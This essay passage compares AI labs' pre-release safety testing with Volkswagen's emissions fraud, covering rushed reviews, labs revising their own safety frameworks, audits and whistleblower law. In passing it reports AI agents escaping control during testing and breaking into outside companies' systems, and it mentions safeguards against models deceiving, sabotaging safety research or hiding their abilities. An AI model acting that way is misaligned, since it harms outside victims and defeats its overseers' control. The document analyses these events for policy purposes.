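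### What a short window can miss

Short safety reviews are most likely to miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 conversations, and access limits let testers run 1,000 conversations a day. They would have about a 39% chance of seeing the behaviour in five days and about a 95% chance in 30 days. If three organisations split that limit equally, each would have only about a 15% chance in five days. After launch, at a million conversations a day, the behaviour would occur about 100 times daily.

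If the testers could run 10,000 conversations a day, five days would give them a more than 99% chance of encountering the behaviour. Automation solves this problem when testers have good access and their software recognises the behaviour. It helps much less with behaviour that nobody thought to look for, because a person may have to notice an odd reply and design a new test.

Some experiments also depend on people, such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps participants with a difficult task like planning a laboratory procedure. Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 on a range of biology tests, but in an uplift trial with experts it was slightly less helpful, and the experts' plans contained slightly more critical errors. A lab with time only for the quicker tests would have got a different impression of the model and erred on the side of caution. But another model might do poorly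 on standard questions and still greatly help someone who knew how to use it.

Testers also need time to find out how capable a model is with better tools. On one of Anthropic's tests of AI research, Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with an experimental set of tools as with the standard one. A team that tested only with the standard tools would have seriously underestimated the model. Customers and attackers have no launch deadline, so they can keep trying new tools for months.

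When a model passes nearly all the existing tests, someone has to build harder ones. Opus 4.6 solved almost all the tasks in a standard set of hacking challenges when given 30 attempts at each, and Anthropic concluded that its existing hacking benchmarks could no longer track progress. The company also relied on a staff survey to judge whether the model could replace a junior researcher, because it could no longer answer that question with benchmarks.

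Harder tests can be slow and expensive to develop. One testing company that Axios spoke to was asked for a benchmark that required models to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws, and expected to pay $50,000 to $100,000 for information about each flaw. A short testing window makes it almost impossible to develop a new test after seeing what the model can do, though a longer one would help little without the money.

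Labs also need time to act on the problems they find in testing. In OpenAI's tests, an early version of GPT-4o refused to identify people from their voices in 83% of the cases where it should have refused, compared with 98% for the released version. A team that finds a problem two days before a launch can report it, but may not have time to retrain the model and test it again. If it doesn't, it has to release the model with the problem, remove a feature or delay the launch.

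### Shortened, skipped and falsified reviews

The harm a deadline does depends on what leaders know. After a shortened review, they have less information than they wanted, but they can allow for that if someone tells them how little testing was done. If staff skip the review, leaders have no results, though they may know that. Falsified results are worse because they make leaders believe a test was passed when it was not.

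The GPT-4o and o3 cases involve shortened reviews. OpenAI's leaders had agreed to the GPT-4o plan and knew the timing was tight, so the testers were not deceiving them. But people who began using the model in May did not learn about the single week of testing until the *Washington Post* reported it in July. Labs could largely solve this by publishing the date each group of testers got access and the version they received, so that readers can take a short testing window into account.

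A shortened review can still become misleading if testers rush their last checks, like the tester who had done 92 out of 100 by Friday afternoon. A system card listing 100 completed checks would look the same whether she spent an hour or a minute on each. None of the people who criticised OpenAI's tests accused their colleagues of inventing results.

Musk's lawyer maintained that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Murati and McCauley testified to something narrower, that Altman had falsely told colleagues the lawyers saw no need for one. If Murati's check with Kwon led OpenAI to carry out the review after all, the alleged attempt to skip it failed because a senior colleague did not take the chief executive's word.

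Of these cases, this one comes closest to the deception at Volkswagen. But Volkswagen's staff deceived regulators, whereas in Murati's account the head of the company misled a subordinate about whether a rule applied. If that account is accurate, it is evidence that a leader treated a safety review as an obstacle, but not that the staff responsible for the review were pressured to fake it.

Leaders do sometimes delay a launch. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was delaying its Astra model because hackers might use it to overwhelm human defenders (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

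## Whether labs need to cheat on tests they write themselves

Volkswagen's engineers could not change the emissions limit they had to meet. Regulators set it and published the test, and the company could not sell a car without their certificate. An AI lab largely decides which safety tests to run on a new model, what result would count as dangerous, and whether the model has reached it. If a requirement threatens a launch deadline, the lab's leaders can change the requirement, so nobody has to falsify a result.

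If this difference matters as much as it seems to, faked safety tests should be rare at AI labs and convenient changes to the rules should be common. The actions of four labs in 2025 and 2026 mostly fit that prediction.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the company had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Under the new version, it could release a high-risk model after taking appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and it would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if another lab had already released a similar one. OpenAI also wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

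A carmaker with such a clause could raise its NOx limit whenever a competitor sold a dirtier car. The usual argument for the clause is that one lab's restraint does little good when people can get an equally dangerous system elsewhere. That argument has some merit, but the clause lets the least careful lab set the standard for the others.

OpenAI also stopped assessing its models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. It said it would instead rely on its terms of service, restrictions on using its models in political campaigns, and monitoring after release. An anonymous safety researcher outside OpenAI found this reasonable because persuasion is hard to measure before a launch. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that labs might drop risks from their rules just as their models were getting close to posing them.

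Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the company's revised framework no longer required tests of fine-tuned models. In the same month, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had run these tests only on older, less capable models. By dropping the requirement, OpenAI stopped falling short of it without doing any more testing. The company had presumably started the revision well before the article appeared, and Adler was happy overall that it had updated the framework.

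### A launch without a model card

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and advertised it as the company's most capable model, but published no model card. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) lists three occasions when Google had promised such reports: a White House meeting in July 2023, a G7 code of conduct that October and a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A Google DeepMind spokesperson said on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later Google had still not published one. The spokesperson did not answer questions about whether Google had given the model to British or American government testers.

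Outsiders could not tell whether Google was slow with its paperwork or had found something it preferred not to publish. Slowness is more likely, since nobody has produced evidence that the tests went badly. But Volkswagen had to submit its emissions figures before it could sell its cars. A lab that can release a model first and report the test results later can delay an awkward result, which is easier than faking it, at least for the few weeks before people notice that the report is missing.

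Labs also decide which releases need a new safety report. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model. A similar question came up in February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance, and the updated Deep Think scored 84.6% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro.

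In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked Google about these evaluations. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. This is plausible, but the only evidence is the timing and the jump in the score.

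### Sixteen employees and a threshold

Anthropic faced a harder decision with Claude Opus 4.6. Its Responsible Scaling Policy included a threshold called AI R&D-4, for a model that could fully automate the job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. Anthropic had chosen benchmark scores in advance so that it could easily conclude that a model scoring well below them had not reached the threshold. It reported that Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those scores.

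The company therefore relied mainly on staff's impressions of the model and on a survey of 16 employees. None of them believed that Opus 4.6, with the tools available then or soon, could replace such a researcher. Some thought that with powerful enough tools it might already be close to the threshold. The assessment team wrote a report, a second internal team criticised it, and the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decided that the model had not crossed the threshold.

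Anthropic's reason was that its benchmarks consisted of short tasks, while a researcher has to work coherently with colleagues over long periods. This is sensible, since someone can pass every exam in a subject and still be unable to do the job. The benchmarks were also only meant to clear models with low scores, so a high score did not prove that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. Still, Anthropic had chosen the test, and when it no longer comfortably cleared the model, the company turned to a more subjective one.

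If the sixteen people were a random sample, their unanimous answer would be compatible with up to about one in six of Anthropic's staff disagreeing (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). They also worked for the company that wanted to release the model, although few outsiders would have known the job well enough to judge.

Staff had less reason to slant their answers because Anthropic would do much of the extra work whether or not Opus 4.6 was over the threshold. A model over the threshold would need ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case explaining how Anthropic had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report to that standard for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to depend on judgements about whether a model was over the threshold.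 It published the Opus 4.6 report on 10 February, shortly after the launch.

### The end of Anthropic's promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy. Earlier versions implied that the company would stop developing or releasing models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The new version dropped this commitment.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, because some models had clearly approached them but nobody could establish whether they had crossed them. The political climate had turned against regulation. And a company acting alone might be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models. The research organisation RAND described one security standard, for protecting a model's weights against the most capable attackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic acknowledged that it could have defined the later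 safeguards to be easy to satisfy, but said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

Anthropic concluded that it might not be able to meet its own target with the means it had. Volkswagen's supervisors were in a similar position in 2006 and chose to cheat, but Anthropic could announce the problem and change the target.

The old policy also put pressure on the people who judged the models. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant capabilities. He did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Karnofsky was defending the new policy, so he had a reason to stress the faults of the old one. But it is unusual for someone so senior to say that a safety rule was distorting his own company's assessments, and his account is some of the best evidence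 that safety reviewers can face Dieselgate-style pressure.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that the pressure arose because declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. They also show that Anthropic moved the threshold that Opus 4.6 had approached. The new policy's only threshold for AI research is the ability to compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which had been the test for the next level up, AI R&D-5. The change came in the same month as the survey of 16 employees.

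How much protection the public lost is debatable. Since its second version, the policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had doubted that the company would ever pause. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals. But the company sets those goals, grades its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports.

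Williams and Freund were unhappy with the change at first but came round to it because they thought admitting a constraint was better than keeping a promise nobody would follow. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists six versions between September 2023 and April 2026. Some revision is healthy in a field that changes this fast, but a limit is a weak constraint on a launch if the company that set it can rewrite it every few months.

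### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI said in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that this meant "activating the associated safeguards". Fortune (2026) quoted the company's list of them: safety training, automated monitoring, restricted access to advanced capabilities and enforcement against abusers. These mostly guard against people misusing the model.

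The Midas Project accused OpenAI of leaving out another set of safeguards, meant to prevent the model itself from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI's framework required these for any model at the High level. By then a California law, SB 53, had made such frameworks binding, so a breach could be illegal.

OpenAI denied breaking the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards applied only to a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said its tests and experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. But it also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was using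 other tests as stand-ins.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the field in completing tasks on its own, and said OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rule before the release.

OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model reached the High level in hacking, and assumed as a precaution that it did. It also had no definitive test for autonomy, but there it accepted the more convenient answer. This shows how much a lab can settle by interpretation, whereas Volkswagen could not decide that the NOx limit applied only in conjunction with something else. OpenAI's choice does not show bad faith, because the stand-in tests may have been good.

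OpenAI was fairly open about what it had done. It explained its interpretation in the system card, where its critics found it. According to Gallagher, OpenAI also conceded in the card that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. No independent body could rule on the dispute before the launch, and the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

A numerical limit is harder to reinterpret, but xAI reinterpreted one of its own. In August 2025, Gallagher writes, the company adopted a rule that it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. xAI may have trained it to be slightly more honest to meet the limit, which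 would be a modest success for the rule, or the score may have been a coincidence. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which collects complaints like this one and does not count the times labs followed their rules.

### Whether less fraud means less harm

There is no good evidence that anyone at these four labs invented a safety result in any of these cases. Most of what critics know comes from documents the labs published, and anyone can compare an old framework with a new one. Labs have less need for fraud when they set their own thresholds. An employee who might otherwise have had to forge a test result can instead help write a memo on why the threshold needs revising, which is legal and may be justified.

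However, labs also make promises to customers and the public, and those can be false even if no regulator has set a test. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight while failing to follow its own internal policies. OpenAI had told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested these allegations, but if they are correct, OpenAI misrepresented its safety work even though it had no external safety test to pass.

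The other conclusion, that the harm becomes harder to detect because no rule is broken, is only partly true. Outsiders can easily see that a lab has changed its framework, but they have much more trouble working out how much danger the change added. Because emissions had a fixed limit, the West Virginia researchers could report how far each car exceeded it. Nobody can produce such a figure for Anthropic's new research threshold or for the persuasion tests that OpenAI dropped. Outsiders know about the survey of 16 employees only because Anthropic described it.

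Barkett and colleagues proposed a test for telling learning from drift. OpenAI's clause looks like drift by that test, because it names a rival's release as a reason to adjust. Anthropic gave reasons of both kinds. Its uncertainty about the thresholds came from experience with real models, which looks like learning, but it also argued that restraint made little sense unless competitors matched it, which looks like drift.

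The lack of fraud reflects well on the people who work at labs, but it is very little evidence that their models are safe. The second conclusion matters more to the public, because a cyberattack does the same damage whether the lab falsified a test beforehand or dropped it.

### Rules that labs write and governments enforce

The difference between labs and carmakers is narrowing. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) describes what SB 53 requires of AI developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. A developer that breaks its own safety framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Developers must not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and they must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

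California still lets each lab decide what its framework contains, which gives labs a reason to promise less. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher considers the framework much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, because it defines levels of risk without tying binding safeguards to them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had complied.

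OpenAI also wrote a separate document for legal purposes in May 2026. In it, the company promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and to assign the model to one of three tiers for each. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had published no tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra by mid-September. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its safety work. It had given Astra the highest rating for hacking under that framework, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide the model's dangers. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework contains no assessment of loss of control.

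In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI urged California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

The European Union goes into more detail about how labs should test. Its Code of Practice explains how companies can comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it, while Meta has not and must show compliance another way. Signatories commit to having independent external evaluators test each new frontier model. Those evaluators should have enough computing power, staff and access, possibly including access to a version of the model with few safeguards. The code recommends giving them at least 20 business days before release, whereas some testers have reported getting days rather than weeks. Enforcement was due to begin in August 2026.

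A lab does not need external evaluators for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. This is a reasonable way to avoid repeating work, but it could revive the argument over Deep Think, where Google relied on the evaluation of an older model.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX promised to hire outside auditors under a September 2026 accord with the White House, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They have until 31 December to do so, but the standards on internal controls and the reviews by their boards are not due until January, so the companies may hire auditors before those standards are settled. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the accord is nonbinding.

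Financial auditors check a company's accounts against rules it did not write. In the United States, a private board of experts sets these rules under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Gallagher argues that AI needs something similar, because even an honest audit proves little if the standard requires almost nothing. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would create licensed organisations to judge whether labs' frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds.

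### Whether binding tests would encourage concealment

If a government set the limits and barred any model that exceeded them, labs would be in much the same position as Volkswagen in 2006. Anthropic's experience suggests that labs would then have a stronger motive to conceal that a model exceeded the limits. Its promise to pause was voluntary and had an escape clause, but Karnofsky still felt pressure to find that its models were below the thresholds.

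Current fines would do little to counter this. In early 2026 Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. Suppose a lab of that size expects a new model to raise its revenue by 5%. Each month of delay would cost it about $83 million. If hiding a bad result avoided a one-month delay, and the lab had a 10% chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed $830 million for hiding it to lose money on average. This leaves out lawsuits and lost trust, which might cost far more than the fine, as they did at Volkswagen.

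Governments could also make the consequences of failure less severe. A bad result might lead to extra safeguards or a longer outside review instead of an indefinite ban, much as Anthropic's promise of a sabotage report made less depend on its threshold decision. Credit for an honest total had the same effect on the tester with 92 checks. But milder consequences deter less, and a ban may be right for the most dangerous models.

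A fixed, published test would also be easier to game, as the emissions test was for Volkswagen. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors choose their own measures, adjust the scope of an audit as problems emerge and protect their criteria against gaming.

The stronger motive to hide bad results that binding tests create is a poor reason to leave labs in charge of their own tests. Without an emissions limit, Volkswagen would have had nothing to hide, and its cars would have been at least as dirty. Binding tests prohibit some harm that was previously allowed, so they could reduce harm even if fraud increased, depending on how often outsiders could catch it.

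### What outside testers could find

The researchers who exposed Volkswagen did not need the company's permission, but testers of unreleased AI models need permission from the labs, and Lawrence Chan told Axios that they "have to stay on their good side". A tester who publishes something embarrassing may get less access to the next model, which matters even if the lab never threatens anyone.

Brundage and colleagues found that labs can substantially influence when an outside assessment takes place, what it covers and whether anyone publishes the results, usually through private contracts. They propose four levels of assurance for audits. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, and the best current practice reaches only the first level. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the lab only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is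 feasible yet. Some contributors work for testing organisations that would gain business from more audits, but this account of what testers can do at present is unflattering to them.

The auditors promised under the White House accord may get better access, but they will be working for the companies they audit, and a company could look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. They also want researchers to study ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the labs.

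Outsiders can check a lab's claims more easily once it releases a model, because anyone can buy access and compare the model's behaviour with the system card. This is the nearest equivalent to testing a Volkswagen on the road in California. Developers exposed the mismatch in Llama 4 this way within days. If a lab falsely claimed that a model refused dangerous requests, someone would probably find out.

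Testing the released model would not reveal whether the lab had skipped a test, discarded a bad result or lost control of an experimental model that it never sold. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed its own records and discovered that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier without anyone noticing. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the public would not have known if Anthropic had kept quiet. Freedman runs a group that supports licensed verifiers, but the example is a good one. Hugging Face did notice the attack on its own systems, so victims can sometimes provide the outside check that a road test does, though only after the damage has begun. Otherwise, outsiders depend on the lab's honesty or on an employee who speaks up, whom SB 53 may protect.

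Discovery alone also did not end the Volkswagen case; the truth came out only after regulators threatened to withhold certificates. According to California's complaint, OpenAI answered the attorney general's subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. California had no certificate to withhold from OpenAI, so it went to court.

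## Whether skilled staff who can leave resist the pressure

A lab cannot fake a safety review without the staff who carry it out, and any of them could refuse or tell someone outside. AI researchers would plausibly do so more readily than the bankers at Wells Fargo. They understand the risks, so a manager would struggle to persuade them that skipping a test is harmless. Rivals want to hire them, so they have less to fear from dismissal. Journalists listen to them, so punishing one may cause a scandal. If all of this is right, leaders have little power to penalise a researcher for saying that a target is infeasible, and one of the conditions for Volkswagen-style pressure is missing.

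### What Volkswagen's engineers understood

Volkswagen's engineers were experts too. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, James Liang had worked in the company's diesel development department since 1983, and he and his colleagues began to design the new engine in about 2006. He admitted helping to design the defeat device. Building it required skilled engineers, unlike opening a fake account at Wells Fargo, which a banker could do with no training.

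Volkswagen also had help from IAV, an engineering company in Berlin. IAV's plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice describes a two-day meeting in February 2007 at which engineers from both companies discussed whether they could produce an engine that met the limit. They used harmless-sounding names for the software, such as the "acoustic function". By 2008 at the latest, an IAV manager knew what the software was for and told his staff to keep working on it. Volkswagen owned half of IAV and was its largest customer, so IAV could have lost a great deal of work by refusing.

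Some Volkswagen engineers knew the device was wrong and objected in 2006 and again before the company added the steering wheel check in 2013. Their superiors overruled them both times. The second time, the engineers asked a more senior supervisor to decide, so he became responsible for the decision, but they still had to do the work.

According to the Justice Department, Volkswagen supervisors approved a script on 18 August 2015 for the next day's meeting with California regulators. The script continued to conceal the defeat device, because the company still hoped to get its 2016 models approved. At the meeting, an employee departed from the script and told the regulators the truth, and a supervisor admitted to the device 15 days later. The regulators deserve much of the credit, since they had already threatened to withhold approval, but this disclosure to an outsider achieved more than years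 of objections inside the company.

AI researchers may have a stronger motive to refuse, since some of them think the technology could kill them. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. But his estimate was for AI as a whole. A tester with eight unfinished checks on one model faces a much smaller and less certain danger, and an expert can easily think of respectable reasons why those checks don't matter.

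### Whether a rival offers a way out

AI researchers can change jobs, but moving to a rival only lets them escape the pressure if the rival treats launches differently. Jacob Coxon, who worked on how to train models, spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic before he resigned in September 2026. He thought that "neither company is acting responsibly". Only a few companies train frontier models, so a researcher who objects to how all of them behave has to give up that kind of work.

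Wells Fargo's experience is also a reason to doubt that being able to leave is enough. Turnover in its branches was high, and many who left presumably went to jobs they preferred, but the bank replaced them and kept its sales goals.

In one respect, high pay makes it harder to leave. Labs pay staff partly in shares that vest, meaning employees earn them gradually by staying. Suppose a lab grants an engineer $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years. If she resigns after one year, she gives up $3 million, or $6 million if she expects the shares to double. A rival might offer her a similar grant, but she would get no such grant if she left the industry to criticise it.

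Vested shares make it easier for an employee to resist pressure once she can sell them, because someone with several million dollars in the bank can afford to refuse an order. Anthropic has recently gone public, so more of its staff may soon be in that position.

OpenAI's former exit terms put even vested shares at risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later criticised the labs' haste, had nearly $2 million in vested equity when he left OpenAI in 2024. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that he risked this money by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the terms. Kokotajlo's refusal shows that some researchers will risk a fortune to speak freely, but this one case can't show how many others signed and kept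 quiet, because outsiders would not have heard from them.

Staff can also lose their jobs. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the firing was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and her former colleagues may not know either, but some of them will take the firing as a warning.

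| | Wells Fargo branch staff | Volkswagen engineers | AI lab researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | A wage, with bonuses of $250 to $800 a quarter in 2012 | A professional salary | Salary plus shares that can be worth millions of dollars |
| Alternatives | Other banks and sales jobs | Other carmakers and suppliers, one of them half owned by Volkswagen | A few frontier labs and many other technology companies |
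| Professional standing | Low; many were inexperienced | High, but little known to the public | High, with a public audience |
| Cost of refusing | Often the job | Superiors overruled objections; no known dismissals for objecting | Unvested shares, influence and possibly the job |

AI researchers are in a stronger position than Wells Fargo's bankers on every row of the table, and few of them would struggle to pay the rent if they refused. They look much more like Volkswagen's engineers, whose superiors apparently got them to do the work without threatening anyone.

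### What staff have said

Staff at AI labs criticise their employers unusually often. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Sayidali and colleagues, the signatories objected that their confidentiality agreements were so broad that they could not speak about the dangers they saw. They also said that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

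In February 2026, several researchers responsible for safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly within about a week, as Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up*. In October, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, published his reasons for leaving in *The Atlantic*.

Robinson's complaint bears most directly on launch deadlines. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and fails to take the care he thinks it needs. He also called his former colleagues smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. He described haste and poor planning but did not accuse them of faking anything. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring.

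Of the statements that lab employees have signed, the largest is the weakest evidence of defiance. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs signed "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow AI development, but they did not ask any company to slow down now. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. An employee takes little risk by signing something that her boss has signed. The letter shows that concern about AI is widespread and respectable inside the labs, but it does not give a tester the support she would need to delay next week's launch.

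Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, took a greater risk than Coxon by publicly agreeing with parts of his resignation statement while still working there. Marks wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Hubinger was still at Anthropic later that month, when he endorsed an essay by Amodei on slowing down. Senior staff at Anthropic can therefore say alarming things about the industry in public and keep their jobs, perhaps partly because their chief executive says similar things.

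Other staff talk only anonymously. In November 2026, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep those models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Researchers with direct knowledge of the matter feared executives would choose profits over safety, and employees at more than one company thought their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

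These are fears about what executives might do, not evidence that anyone has falsified a test. The sources' anonymity suggests that they expected some penalty for speaking openly, though confidentiality agreements could also explain it. They also describe a real argument about whether to release the models at all. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us" and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

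### Whether anyone listens

The public does pay attention to AI researchers. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of interest in the following days, which the labs' chief executives increased by calling for a slowdown.

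That month, Amodei published his essay, OpenAI made a similar pledge to slow down and suspended training of its strongest models, and the White House signed its voluntary accord with the companies. But Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). It is hard to say how much of this was due to Coxon, because the labs were also disclosing new cases of AI agents breaking into outside systems.

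Bankers could also go to the press, but Wells Fargo kept its sales goals for more than two years after the *Los Angeles Times* investigation. AI researchers get a much faster response, but the bankers could be more specific, describing forged signatures and naming the sales goals behind them. Coxon's warning about a race to superintelligence reached far more people, though it gave regulators less to investigate.

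### What labs promise in writing

Some labs have promised not to punish staff who raise concerns. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, including whether the company has a strong "speak-up culture".

| Company | Score for speak-up culture |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, G42 | 90% |
| Microsoft, xAI | 75% |
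| OpenAI | 25% |
| Nvidia | 10% |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon, Magic, Naver, Cohere | 0% |

Anthropic's framework let staff report breaches anonymously to the officer in charge of the policy, or to board members if the complaint was about that officer, and included a promise to protect them from retaliation. The company also said it would not impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. No other company in the assessment made that promise. OpenAI's framework included a whistleblower policy but no promise not to retaliate, even after the dispute over Kokotajlo's shares.

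The scores measure what companies have written down. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company's practice may be better or worse than its documents, and a zero for Google DeepMind does not mean that its staff are afraid to speak. xAI scored 75% here but only 5% for how it deals with risks, so a lab can promise to protect people who report breaches of its rules even if it has few firm rules.

Even Anthropic's reporting channel has a gap. It covers failures to comply with the company's own policy, so an employee who thinks the company has just made a rule too weak has no breach to report.

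### What the law protects

Whistleblower law has a similar gap. No single federal law protects all whistleblowers in the United States, and Sayidali and colleagues explain that the Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees. Other laws protect private-sector staff only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most warnings about AI don't qualify. Most states, though not New York, protect only reports of illegal acts.

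California's SB 53 protects employees who report safety risks only when those risks are catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards critics wanted.

These rules probably protect an employee who exposes a fraud better than one who exposes a rushed test. SB 53 forbids labs from making false statements about catastrophic risk, so an employee who reveals that her lab invented a safety result can report a violation. If the lab instead tested the model for three days, thought that was enough and said so, she may have nothing illegal to report. Yet shortened reviews and loosened rules are far better documented at AI labs than invented results.

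To close the gap, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 that would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, also covering contractors. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, consider Grassley's bill the best proposal so far but say it still leaves gaps.

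### Leaving a lab and stopping a launch

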